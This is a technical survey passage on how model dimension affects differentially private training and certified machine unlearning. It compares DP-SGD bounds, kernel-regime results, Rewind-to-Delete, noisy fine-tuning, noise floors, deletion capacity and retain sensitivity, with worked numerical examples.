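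An algorithm cannot simply leave out the noise perpendicular to the span, because the span depends on the private records. The scores in the fingerprinting proof help explain why a boundary makes this worse. If θ contains no information about a non-contributor's record x, the score ⟨θ, x⟩ varies randomly by about ‖θ‖/√d. Inside a ball of radius 1, this variation is at most about 1/√d, so a contributor's slightly higher score is easy to detect. Without the boundary, θ can be much longer, and the larger random variation hides this difference. Arora and colleagues also note that their high-dimensional results depend on the final weights being free to grow large.

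Removing the boundary does not help with every convex loss. In Liu and Lu's unbounded example, each coordinate affects the loss separately, so noise in any direction can increase the loss.

### Gradients that fade gradually

Few models have gradients that are exactly zero outside a small set of directions. Li and colleagues therefore replace rank with a measure of how quickly the gradient shrinks as directions are removed. For each k, G_k is the greatest length that the gradient of the average loss can have, at any setting of the weights, after k fixed directions are removed from it. G₀ is the ordinary slope limit G, and G_d is zero. For a generalized linear model with data of rank r, G_k is already zero at k = r.

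Their main theorem assumes a convex loss, no boundary on the weights, and G_k ≤ G·k^(−c) for some c above 1/2. The excess risk of DP-SGD is then at most of order

G·D·(√log(1/δ) / (nε))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. This bound contains no d. It comes from dividing the directions into k important ones and the rest. Noise in the important directions costs about √(k·log(1/δ))/(nε), and the gradient in the others costs about k^(−c), both multiplied by G·D. A larger k raises the first cost and lowers the second, and the best k balances them. With the same million records and c = 1, the balance is at about 4,200 directions, and the bound is about 0.0002 times G·D. At c = 0.6, it is at about 86,000 directions, and the bound is 0.001. In this theorem, the balancing value of k is the effective dimension.

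The threshold of 1/2 comes from comparing how fast the noise grows with how fast the gradient shrinks. Over a long run, noise builds up in all the unimportant directions, so treating them as one block would bring √d back into the bound. Li and colleagues instead divide them into blocks that double in size. From one block to the next, the length of the noise vector grows by a factor of √2, while the gradient shrinks by a factor of 2^c. Their product decreases only if c is greater than 1/2, and then the contributions of all the blocks add up to a total that does not depend on d.

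They tested the prediction on an artificial problem with 10,000 records at ε = 2. DP-SGD searched for the point with the smallest average distance to the data, with each direction given a weight. When the weights were equal, the loss grew with the number of dimensions. When the weights decayed across directions, the loss stayed almost constant. By the paper's formula, G_k in the two decaying cases falls only as k^(−1/4) and k^(−1/2), just outside the range of the theorem. The threshold of 1/2 may therefore be a limit of the proof and not the point at which dimension starts to matter.

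### Measurements during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way by fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They trained about 7 million of its parameters at ε = 8 and reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. At each of 2,000 steps, they saved the average clipped gradient before adding noise. They then calculated the main directions of these gradients. The singular value of the k-th direction, which measures its strength, fell roughly as k^(−0.6).

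They then retrained the model, keeping only the part of each gradient along the top 10, 20 or 100 directions, while still adding noise to all 7 million parameters. With 100 directions, the model recovered its original accuracy. This result is stronger evidence than the singular values, because any 2,000 gradients span at most 2,000 directions, however complex the task. It shows that 100 directions contained enough signal to learn this task, and the 90% accuracy shows that noise in the millions of other directions did little damage.

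The exponent of 0.6 does not establish the theorem's condition, although it appears to satisfy it, because singular values and G_k measure different things. A singular value gives the strength of one direction, averaged over the gradients of one run, whereas G_k bounds the part of the gradient outside the first k directions, at every possible setting of the weights. If the singular values followed k^(−0.6) indefinitely, the typical length of that part would fall only as about k^(−0.1), far too slowly for the theorem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements do not fully confirm the condition, even near the trained weights.

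### Wide networks in the kernel regime

Theorists have tried to extend the linear argument to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network with suitable random starting weights, training changes each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of the changes:

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨∇f(W₀, x), W − W₀⟩.

Here W₀ is the starting weights, and the gradient ∇f(W₀, x) is a fixed feature vector for the input x. The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors, which measures how much training on one input changes the prediction on another. The kernel regime is the range of widths where this approximation is accurate. The network is non-convex overall, but it behaves like a linear model near its starting weights.

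Shen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning for Multi-layer Neural Networks*, used this approximation to bound the excess risk of DP-SGD. Their bound has a term for unfinished training, a term for the error of the linear approximation, and a privacy term that grows with the width m as

m²·√T / (n²ε²),

where T is the number of steps. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning*, restate the same bound in a published summary. A layer that connects m units to m others has m² weights, so the privacy term grows in proportion to the parameter count. Apart from √T and some smaller factors, it is the square of the worst-case convex rate √d/(nε).

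The error bound in Shen and colleagues' theorem still depends on dimension, because widening the network reduces the approximation error but increases the privacy error. The theorem also requires the number of training examples, n, to be at least of the order of the network's width, m. Shen and colleagues call this its main weakness, because kernel theory usually concerns networks with far more units than training examples. At a fixed clipping length, the minimum width grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training multiplies it by 128. They expect a condition like that of Li and colleagues to remove the dependence on the number of weights, but they have not proved it. Their version of DP-SGD also projects the weights back into a ball after every step, so the simple rank argument does not apply to it.

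Another result in the kernel regime concerns Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives a rate of √d/(nε) for private gradient descent when the data are separable in the kernel's features. A width that grows only as a power of a logarithm is sufficient for this rate and essentially necessary.

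Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, did remove the parameter count, for a simpler network. In their random features model, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the d weights of the second layer train, with a squared loss. For inputs with q features, the excess risk is at most of order

q/(nε) + √(q/n) + √(n/q^(3/2)),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term follows from the linear-prediction argument. An input's feature vector in the second layer has length about √d, so clipping has to allow gradients of about that length. But a wider model also learns faster, and its total training time (steps multiplied by step size) can shrink to about q/d. The noise that builds up in each weight is proportional to the clipping length times the training time, divided by nε, which comes to q/(√d·nε). Multiplying by the feature length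 √d gives q/(nε), and d cancels.

The earlier dimension-free bounds do not achieve this. In the random features model the data have rank n as soon as d is well above n, and Bombari and Mondelli calculate that the bounds of Song, Li, Arora and their colleagues then allow an error of order 1/ε. At ε = 1, that is no better than always predicting zero. But their own theorem has narrow conditions, requiring d to be at least of order n², and n to be well above q and well below q^(3/2). They give the image dataset CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of about 3,000 features each, as an example of the second condition. For a dataset of that size at ε = 1, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.24 and 0.55 before constants and logarithms, and the first condition requires on the order of 2.5 billion parameters. The theorem therefore shows why the parameter count can drop out of the error bound, but does not guarantee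 a small error at this size.

The two groups also reached different results with small networks on handwritten digits at ε = 1. Shen and colleagues trained on 5,000 images and found the lowest test error at an intermediate width. Bombari and Mondelli trained on 50,000 and found that accuracy rose up to about 100,000 parameters, then stayed level up to about 10 million. Shen and colleagues used the same learning rate, clipping length and number of passes at every width, while Bombari and Mondelli tuned the settings for each width and found that larger models do best with fewer steps. Using the same settings at every width can therefore make width look more harmful than it is, although the two experiments differ in the amount of data.

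### Obstacles in deep networks

The strongest of these theorems concern convex losses. For non-convex generalized linear models, Song and colleagues proved only that noisy gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's length is about √r/(nε), and such a point may be a poor solution.

In a deep network, the important directions can also change during training. A linear model's feature vectors stay fixed, so noise at right angles to them never matters. A deep network's gradients depend on its current weights, and the noise moves those weights by a distance that grows as √d, so a direction that is flat at the trained weights may not be flat that far away. Li and colleagues' condition rules this out by requiring the same k directions to work at every setting of the weights, but nobody has proved that a deep network satisfies it.

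In a generalized linear model, clipping shortens each gradient but keeps it in the span. Song and colleagues proved that clipped training has the same rank-based bound, but for a different loss function. If the clipping length is far below the true gradient lengths, minimizing that loss can leave an error that more data does not remove. The proof requires each example's gradient to be a multiple of a fixed vector, which is not the case in a deep network. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes a slope limit and does not cover clipping. It also requires at least about n² single-example steps for n examples, or 3.6 billion for 60,000, while their fine-tuning runs took 200 to 2,000 steps on batches.

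It is also unclear how far the evidence from fine-tuning extends to other tasks. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Chen, 2026) analyses small convolutional networks that learn their own features, and derives bounds on test loss that depend on feature size relative to the noise. In this theory, private fine-tuning gets worse as the new task's features differ more from those of pretraining. Film reviews are ordinary English, much like the text used to pretrain language models, so the measurements on DistilRoBERTa may come from a favourable case.

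## The view that certified unlearning inherits the cost

The theorems and measurements above concern models trained with privacy noise from the start. Certified unlearning usually starts with a network trained without noise. To certify a deletion, a researcher proves an upper bound on the distance between the unlearned weights and the reference model's, then adds enough Gaussian noise to every weight to mask that distance. The noise vector has length σ√d, as in private training, so high dimension seems to cause the same problem for unlearning.

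The noise level σ depends on how small a distance the researcher can prove between the unlearned and retrained models. In a strongly convex problem, training draws both models towards nearby minima. A neural network's training objective has many minima, and removing a few records can lead training to a different one. The certified methods for such networks differ mainly in how they limit the distance.

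### Limiting the distance between two networks

Output perturbation avoids the problem by clipping the trained weights to length C₀, so any two models are within 2C₀ of each other. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the classical rule gives a noise standard deviation of σ = 9.69·C₀ per parameter. The noise in a network of 20,000 parameters is then about 1,370 times as long as the clipped weight vector.

Newton-style methods estimate the retrained weights in a single step. The gradient g of the retain-set loss gives the slope at the current weights θ, and the Hessian H, a table of the loss's curvatures for every pair of parameters, indicates how far away the minimum is. The new weights are θ − H⁻¹g. This is the retrained optimum if the loss is exactly quadratic; for any other loss, the noise has to mask the remaining error.

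H has d² entries. At four bytes each, H takes up 1.6 gigabytes for a model with 20,000 parameters, 76 terabytes for 4.36 million and 4 million terabytes for a billion. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) lists this d² storage for both the original Newton method, which requires strong convexity, and the constrained Newton step, which extends that method to non-convex networks. A "Hessian-free" variant avoids storing H but stores a vector of length d for every training record, which takes about a terabyte for 60,000 records and 4.36 million parameters.

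In a non-convex network some curvatures are negative, so the plain Newton step may increase the loss. The constrained version adds a constant to every curvature and keeps the weights within a ball of radius R. Its noise formula also requires the smallest curvature and limits on how fast the gradient and the Hessian can change. The parameter count d affects the noise scale σ only through √log(d/ρ), where ρ is a small failure probability. At ρ = 0.01, this factor rises from 4.5 at 4.36 million parameters to 5.0 at a billion. The radius has a much larger effect, because σ grows at least in proportion to R. Mu and Klabjan point out that an algorithm returning arbitrary weights from the ball would also need noise proportional to R. For certification, the Newton step therefore offers little advantage over output perturbation.

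Langevin methods add noise at every gradient step of the original training and keep the weights inside a ball. After many steps the weights settle into a limiting distribution, and further noisy steps on the retain set move them towards the distribution that retraining would have reached. The remaining ε falls exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. Because the noise has to be present during the original training, these methods can't certify a deletion from a network already trained in the ordinary way. They also assume a known smoothness constant, and one version assumes that the limiting distribution satisfies an isoperimetric inequality, which rules out well-separated clusters of likely weights. The non-convex bound depends exponentially on several settings, so the method's developers consider it too loose for practical use. Mu and Klabjan left the method out of their experiments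 for this reason.

Rewind-to-Delete works on a network trained with ordinary gradient descent. The owner saves a checkpoint K steps before the end of a run of T steps. On a deletion request, the owner reloads the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise once. Mu and Klabjan assume that no gradient is longer than G and that the loss is smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. For m deleted records out of n and learning rate η, the noise is

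σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε),

where h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n−m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K.

The powers arise because two training runs that have drifted apart compute different gradients, which can push them further apart. Each step can multiply the gap by 1 + ηL. Suppose the owner deletes 1% of the data, T is 1,000 and ηL is 0.01. Compared with replaying none of the training, replaying 90% reduces the noise by only 42%, and replaying 99% reduces it by 91%. With no replay, doubling L at the same learning rate multiplies the noise by about ten thousand. The parameter count d is not in the formula, but it appears in Mu and Klabjan's bound on the final model's error, which contains the term L·√d·σ. That bound covers non-convex losses whose gradient is zero only at a global minimum.

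| Method | Assumptions | Main influence on σ | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | None beyond clipping | Clipping length | d |
| Constrained Newton step | Smooth loss and Hessian, known smallest curvature, weights in a ball | Radius of the ball | d² |
| Langevin methods | Noisy training, known smoothness, weights in a ball | Radius of the ball | d |
| Rewind-to-Delete | Smooth loss, limited gradients, full-batch gradient descent | Exponential in ηL times the number of steps | d |
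| Noisy fine-tuning | None beyond clipping | Clipping lengths and learning rate | d |

The smoothness requirement excludes many ordinary networks. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the gradient can jump as an input crosses zero, and no finite L exists. Networks with smooth activations have an L, but it is hard to compute for large ones. Mu and Klabjan estimated L and G by sampling, which they acknowledge makes the certification imprecise. They also report that every certified method in their comparison gave reasonable accuracy only at very high ε. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works, found 11 papers on certified unlearning for non-convex models and 98 on approximate methods without a certificate.

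### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues removed the smoothness assumption with clipping. The gradient-clipping version of their method shortens the trained weights to length C₀ to obtain x₀, and then repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · (clip(gₜ, C₁) + λxₜ) + ξₜ₊₁.

Here gₜ is the gradient on a batch from the retain set, clipped to length C₁, and γ is the learning rate. The weight decay λ shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, and ξₜ₊₁ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

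The proof imagines two runs of this update, one from the trained model and one from a model retrained without the forget set. The starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use only the retain set, so the forget set can affect the outcome only through the starting point. Two clipped gradients can differ by at most 2C₁, even if they point in opposite directions, so apart from the noise one step changes the gap to at most

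(1 − γλ) · gap + 2γC₁.

A smoothness assumption would normally guarantee that nearby weights have similar gradients. Clipping makes that unnecessary because the inequality holds for any two gradients.

The noise at each step hides part of the gap. Hiding a part of length a adds qa²/(2σ²) to the Rényi divergence of order q, a measure of how different two distributions are that converts into ε and δ. Without weight decay, the noise must hide a total gap of 2C₀ + 2γC₁T over T steps. Since the cost depends on the square of each part, T equal parts cost only 1/T as much as hiding everything at once. The resulting formula is

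σ² = 9 · log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

More steps help until T reaches C₀/(γC₁). Beyond that, the extra gradients widen the possible gap faster than the extra noise can hide it. At the best T, the variance of the noise in each step is

σ² = 36γC₀C₁ · log(1/δ) / ε².

Lowering the learning rate can make the noise per step as small as desired, but the number of steps rises in proportion. The total noise variance over all T steps is 36C₀²·log(1/δ)/ε² at any learning rate, about 4.4 times the variance in output perturbation. Any benefit from spreading the noise over many steps therefore has to come from gradient steps that repair the model between noise additions.

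With strong weight decay, where γλ lies between ½ and 1, the formula becomes

σ² = 72γλ · log(1/δ) · (C₀(1 − γλ)^T + C₁/λ)² / ε².

The starting gap now shrinks exponentially with T, and so do the original weights.

Koloskova and colleagues also analyse model clipping, which leaves the gradient alone and clips the whole updated weight vector to length C₂ before adding noise:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − γ(gₜ + λxₜ), C₂) + ξₜ₊₁.

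Clipped vectors are never more than 2C₂ apart, so each step multiplies δ by a factor below 1. For ε below 1, it is enough to set

σ² = (8C₂² · ln 1.25 / ε²) · [1 + (1/T) · (ln(1.25/δ) − σ₀²ε²/(8C₀²))],

where σ₀ is the noise added at the start. Within about ln(1.25/δ) steps, or 12 at δ = 0.00001, the required noise comes down to the order of its minimum, 8C₂²·ln 1.25/ε². At an ε close to 1, that minimum corresponds to σ = 1.34·C₂, so the noise in a single weight is typically larger than the length of the entire clipped weight vector.

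### Tests on handwritten digits and small images

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a two-layer network of about 4,000 parameters. They used a convolutional network of about 20,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They deleted a random 10% of the training data and set targets of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They ran fewer than 100 noisy steps, then ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. The later steps need no noise because they don't use the forget set.

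The table gives the number of epochs, or passes through the data, needed to reach each accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning takes up to half as many epochs off retraining when the target accuracy is low, and six or seven off 30 when the target is 50%. On MNIST it was also more accurate than retraining at every budget, especially the small ones. These networks are tiny by current standards, and Koloskova and colleagues expect unlearning to be harder in very large models because of the curse of dimensionality. They also tested a larger image network, but added noise only to a small part on top of frozen, publicly pretrained features.

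The noise levels the paper lists for gradient clipping are too low for ε = 1. In one CIFAR-10 run, C₀ is 0.1, the gradient step is at most 0.1 long, and only one step is noisy. Two models can be 0.398 apart before the noise is added. The run uses σ = 0.281, which by Balle and Wang's exact condition gives an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 0.00001. An ε of 1 would require a σ of about 1.5. Other listed gradient-clipping runs have the same ratio of distance to accumulated noise. Their σ is set by a formula proportional to 1/√ε that omits δ, although the theorem includes it. The output-perturbation runs do include δ, so the comparison between the two methods favours noisy fine-tuning.

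### How much of the trained model survives

Koloskova and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 run with a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay of 50, C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and σ = 0.25. Accuracy falls almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then overtakes retraining after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. They infer that the procedure "does not completely erase all prior training".

The settings leave almost nothing of the original weights. The learning rate times the weight decay is 0.5, so every step halves them, and after 30 steps they are at 0.5^30, or about one billionth, of their original size. Each step adds noise of length 0.25·√20,000, or about 35, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.1. The paper's appendix gives 11 steps and a σ of 0.257 for the same settings, which would leave slightly more of the original weights. The next table breaks down the weight vector at the end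 of the noisy phase.

| Source of the final weights | Length after 11 steps | Length after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | at most 0.01 | at most 0.00000002 |
| All gradient steps together | at most 0.2 | at most 0.2 |
| Accumulated noise | about 42 | about 41 |

Of the 17 gradient-clipping runs listed for CIFAR-10, 13 start by clipping the trained weights to a length of 1 or less. In all 17, the noise at the end is at least about 400 times as long as what remains of the original weights. Model clipping removes the original weights even faster. In a typical run, C₂ and σ are both 0.5, so the noise has length 71 and the next step clips the whole vector back to 0.5, which shrinks what remains of the original weights by a factor of about 141 each time.

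It is therefore unclear what a warm start contributes. A run from random weights through the same noisy steps would show this, but the appendix doesn't include one. The output-perturbation results are close to such a control, because the noise has a norm about 1,370 times that of the clipped weights. The network still reached 50% accuracy five epochs sooner than retraining did, and information retained from the original model is unlikely to explain the difference.

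The scale of the starting weights, which can change how quickly a network learns, is a more plausible explanation for the advantage. The standard random initialization gives this network a weight vector of length about 15, compared with about 42 after the noisy steps in the plotted run. Koloskova and colleagues also list different clipping and noise settings for different compute budgets, and choosing the best of many settings could produce part of the advantage. The experiments show that fine-tuning from these noisy weights can beat the paper's retraining baseline, but not that the certified procedure preserves useful knowledge.

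### Why noise in every weight does harm

The earlier calculation for a linear model, in which noise changes a prediction by about σ‖x‖, covers only a single output. A layer of a neural network computes many outputs from the same input. If its input has length ‖z‖, the noise in the weights changes each of its h outputs by about σ‖z‖. These changes are independent, so together they disturb the layer's output by about

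σ · √h · ‖z‖.

With σ = 0.1, the disturbance is about 0.22 times the input's length in the first layer of Koloskova and colleagues' MNIST network, which has five outputs. The first layer of Dolgova and Stich's MNIST network has 2,048 outputs, so the same σ gives a disturbance of 4.5 times the input's length. If that layer's useful output is about as long as its input, the noise is much larger than the useful output. The next layer receives this noisy output and adds noise of its own, so the damage can build up with depth.

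In this calculation, the disturbance grows more slowly with size than the length of the whole noise vector does. A layer with h inputs and h outputs has h² weights. If h grows tenfold, the layer has a hundred times as many weights and its noise vector is ten times as long, but the disturbance per unit of input is only about three times as large. The harm depends on the width of each layer and the number of layers. A large network can tolerate some noise if σ is small enough.

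Mu and Klabjan trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, and then removed a small share of the celebrities. For one comparison, they followed earlier papers and fixed σ at 0.01 instead of calculating it from a certificate. The noise vector has a length of about 33, but in the widest layers, which have 512 outputs, the noise shifts the output by only about 0.23 times the input's length. On test images, the area under the ROC curve, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.984 to between 0.948 and 0.953. The difficulty is proving that such a low σ is sufficient at a meaningful ε.

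### The noise floor and the collapse in larger networks

Dolgova and Stich proved that the existing analysis of noisy fine-tuning can't certify an arbitrarily low σ. Let ε_q be the permitted Rényi divergence of order q. When λC₀ is smaller than C₁, the noise in each step must satisfy

σ² ≥ γ(2 − γλ) · (2q/ε_q) · (2 − λC₀/C₁) · C₀C₁.

When λC₀ is at least C₁, σ² must exceed γ(2 − γλ)·(2q/ε_q)·C₁²/λ. Both limits hold for any number of steps, because each clipped gradient can reopen part of the gap that earlier noise has hidden. A smaller learning rate lowers the minimum σ² but increases the number of steps.

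The floor applies only to this proof technique. Dolgova and Stich say that another algorithm or a better analysis might certify unlearning with less noise. The fingerprinting bounds for private training, by contrast, cover every differentially private algorithm. The formula for the floor doesn't contain d either, and d again matters only because it affects the length of the noise vector.

The effect is large even under a weak guarantee for ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with about 5.5 million parameters. With the settings that Dolgova and Stich list for random deletion, the minimum σ at ε = 50 is about 0.054. Each step then adds noise of length about 125, while the clipped gradient moves the weights by at most 0.066. These settings already replace the worst-case starting distance with a much smaller measured one.

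In Dolgova and Stich's test of standard noisy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% as soon as unlearning began and didn't recover during 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. At a batch size of 64, 300 steps cover less than half of the retain set, so the test doesn't rule out a slow recovery. But the network had started from publicly pretrained weights, and adding noise to every weight also damages what it learned in pretraining, which never depended on the forget set. The full retraining used for comparison starts from the undamaged pretrained weights.

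On MNIST, standard noisy fine-tuning lost most of a network's accuracy even when the guarantee was too weak to have practical value. Dolgova and Stich deleted every image of the digit 5 from a network of 4.36 million parameters. Retraining gave a test accuracy of 89%, with fives still in the test set. Noisy fine-tuning gave 14% at ε = 75 and 35% at ε = 90. An ε of 75 allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of about 10^32.

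### A certificate for every starting point

Dolgova and Stich also argue that a certificate can be too strong to be useful. The proof for noisy fine-tuning uses only the clipped length of the starting weights, so it applies to a randomly initialized network as well as to the trained and retrained ones. Suppose that a run fails if the final model falls short of some chosen accuracy. The certificate then implies

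Pr(failure from random weights) ≤ e^ε · Pr(failure from trained weights) + 2δ.

At ε = 1, if runs from the trained model fail 5% of the time, runs from random weights can fail at most about 14% of the time. Anyone could therefore apply the same steps to random weights instead and usually get an equally good result. Doing so is a way of retraining from scratch, so a method that guarantees good accuracy can't take fewer steps than the fastest way of retraining.

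The argument covers any algorithm whose certificate holds for every starting point and whose number of steps is fixed in advance. It also covers ordinary fine-tuning afterwards, since that uses only the retain set. Dolgova and Stich describe it as a tension rather than a strict impossibility, because it assumes that retraining with a 14% failure rate takes about as long as retraining with a 5% rate. The inequality also weakens as ε grows. With a 5% failure rate, its right-hand side reaches 1 at an ε of about 3, at which point it no longer limits how often random starts fail.

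The savings that Koloskova and colleagues report seem to contradict this conclusion, but two explanations could reconcile them. First, their retraining baseline may not be the fastest way to train the network, and starting from a larger random initialization might also be faster. Second, the listed noise levels correspond to an ε of about 7, at which the inequality allows the trained weights to help. The first explanation is more likely because only a small trace of those weights survives.

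The argument does not apply to Rewind-to-Delete, because its proof compares two training runs from the same initial weights, but the noise it requires can grow exponentially. Dolgova and Stich replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a measured one. They train ten pairs of models, one with the deleted data and one without, using the same initial weights, random seeds and data order within each pair. From the distances between the finished models they choose a conservative estimate, Δ(ρ), which the true distance should exceed with a probability of at most ρ. The certificate is conditional on that estimate. If later evidence shows that the estimate was too low, the owner can calculate a weaker guarantee for the same model without repeating the unlearning.

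For random deletions, the chosen distance was 0.5 for the MNIST network, 0.25 for ViT-Tiny and 50 for ResNet-18. Even 0.25 is large compared with what a network can tolerate. Hiding that distance in one step at ε = 1 requires noise with a σ of about 0.93. In a layer with 192 outputs, the basic width of ViT-Tiny, this noise produces a disturbance about 13 times the input's length. Reducing the disturbance to a tenth of the input's length would require the two models to be about 130 times closer. For ResNet-18, Dolgova and Stich used a total ε of 165,000, even with noise applied to one block of parameters at a time.

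## The view that unlearning needs less noise than privacy

Differential privacy has to conceal every record in every possible dataset, and the noise is added before anyone knows which records people will ask to delete. An unlearning certificate only compares models that share the same retain set, and the model's owner knows the forget set. Several researchers therefore argue that unlearning methods add too much noise when they use the noise level that differential privacy requires. They have proved this for convex losses, but the largest reductions in noise depend on curvature that large networks usually lack.

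### Deletion capacity

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches by how many deletions each can handle. The deletion capacity of an algorithm is the largest number of records, m, that it can unlearn while its expected excess risk on new data stays at or below 0.01. The definition assumes the worst choice of m records, so it also covers hostile requests.

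Even retraining has a limited deletion capacity. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the model is their average, with squared error as the loss. If hostile users delete only 1s, the average of the remaining flips falls below the true value of 0.5. After they delete about a sixth of the data, the average is 0.4 and the excess risk reaches 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some problems no unlearning algorithm can have a deletion capacity above a fixed fraction of n, the number of training records.

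Their main result is that deletion capacity falls more slowly with the number of parameters, d, under their method than under differential privacy. Ignoring constants and the factors for ε and δ, differential privacy gives a capacity of about n/√d deletions from n records, while their method gives about n/d^(1/4) for convex losses whose curvature changes smoothly. With a million records and a million parameters, the capacities are about 1,000 and 31,600 deletions. With a billion parameters, they are about 32 and 5,600.

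### Methods that ignore the request

Passive methods leave the model unchanged and rely on privacy noise that hides any m records. Sekhari and colleagues showed that for some losses such methods cannot unlearn even one record when n is below about √d/ε. Huang and Canonne then worked out exactly how their capacity grows. For convex losses and a permitted excess risk of α, it is

nεα / √(d · log(1/δ)),

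up to a constant. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, √α replaces α. With a million records, ε = 1, δ = 0.000001 and α = 0.01, the formulas give about 3 deletions at a million parameters for convex losses and about 27 for strongly convex ones.

Noisy gradient descent achieves the convex capacity if the owner adds m times the noise needed for one record. To show that no private algorithm does better, Huang and Canonne copy each of n/m records m times, as Steinke and Ullman did to strengthen the fingerprinting bound. That bound then applies to n/m records, so the unavoidable error is m times as large as for n records.

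Huang and Canonne state this limit for every unlearning algorithm that stores nothing besides the model. But their proof assumes that the model already hides any m records, so it covers only algorithms that also ignore the forget set. This restriction matters, for example, when the model is the average of n records. Its owner can multiply the average by n, subtract the m deleted records and divide by n − m. This gives exactly the average of the retained records, without noise, in any number of dimensions.

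Huang and Canonne argue that an owner who needs differential privacy anyway gets this much unlearning without giving up anything more. They do not recommend ignoring deletion requests in general.

### Correcting the model before adding noise

The method of Sekhari and colleagues extends the subtraction used for averages to other losses by taking one Newton step. Suppose that no record's loss has a slope above G, that the loss has an upward curvature of at least λ in every direction, and that the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance the weights move.

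At the trained weights θ, the gradients of all n records add up to zero. The gradients of the retained records therefore add up to minus the sum over the deleted ones. This gives the retain-set gradient without access to the retained data, and the Newton step becomes

θ + H⁻¹ · (sum of the deleted records' gradients) / (n − m),

where H is the Hessian of the retain-set loss. The owner computes H by subtracting the deleted records' contribution from a stored Hessian for the full dataset.

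The error of this step follows from three inequalities:

1. The retain-set gradient at θ is at most mG/(n − m) long. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ, the retrained weights are at most mG/(λ(n − m)) away.
2. The Newton step treats the Hessian as constant. Over a distance D, this misjudges the gradient by at most MD²/2.
3. Dividing by λ turns an error in the gradient into an error in the weights.

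The corrected weights are therefore at most

M·G²·m² / (2λ³(n − m)²)

from the retrained ones. This is the constant that Heinzler and colleagues derive; the original bound is four times as large.

With a million records, 1,000 deletions, and G, M and λ all equal to 1, the trained weights can be 0.001 from the retrained ones before the step and at most 0.0000005 from them afterwards. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this reduces the required σ from about 0.005 to 0.0000024. In a model with a million parameters, the length of the noise vector then falls from 4.8 to 0.0024.

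With the correction, the length of the noise grows as √d·(m/n)² instead of √d·m/n, so keeping it constant limits m to about n/d^(1/4) instead of n/√d. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Sekhari and colleagues add a small regularizer, a penalty on large weights that supplies the missing curvature. The owner stores a Hessian instead of the training data, but for a billion parameters the Hessian is too large for the method to be used.

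### Noise fitted to the retained data

The derivation above uses a λ that holds for every possible dataset. Heinzler and colleagues argue that the owner needs only the curvature of the data that remain. They define the retain sensitivity of a retain set R as

RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖,

where Z ranges over all sets of at most m records. Here f(R ∪ Z) stands for the weights after training on R and Z and then unlearning Z, before any noise, and f(R) for the weights trained on R alone.

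The median is an example of how small this can be. Suppose salaries range from 0 to 1 million, and the retained salaries on either side of the median each differ from it by 50. Adding one salary then moves the median by at most 25. The global sensitivity is 500,000, because adding one salary can move the median that far in a dataset where half the salaries are 0 and the rest are 1 million. Noise fitted to the retained data can therefore be 20,000 times smaller than noise fitted to the global sensitivity.

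Differential privacy does not allow this reduction in noise. Two datasets that differ in one record can have very different spacing around the median, so the size of the noise could reveal which dataset the owner used. In unlearning, the actual run and the reference run end with the same retain set, so both use the same noise level.

Retain sensitivity is sufficient to set the noise. Both runs produce normal distributions with the same σ, and their centres are at most RS(R) apart because the actual forget set is one of the candidates for Z. The Gaussian rule with Δ = RS(R) therefore gives the certificate. The noise cannot be fitted to the actual forget set because the reference run has no access to it. Retain sensitivity is also necessary for Gaussian noise, up to constants, if the same noise level has to work for every set of m deletions.

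For a model that minimizes its average loss, the owner can replace λ with λ_R, the smallest curvature of the retain-set loss at any permitted weights. The bound on the distance between the original and retrained weights is proportional to 1/λ, so this replacement reduces the noise to λ/λ_R times its original level. For the Newton step, the noise falls to (λ/λ_R)³ times its original level, because the error bound is proportional to the squared distance divided by λ, and therefore to 1/λ³.

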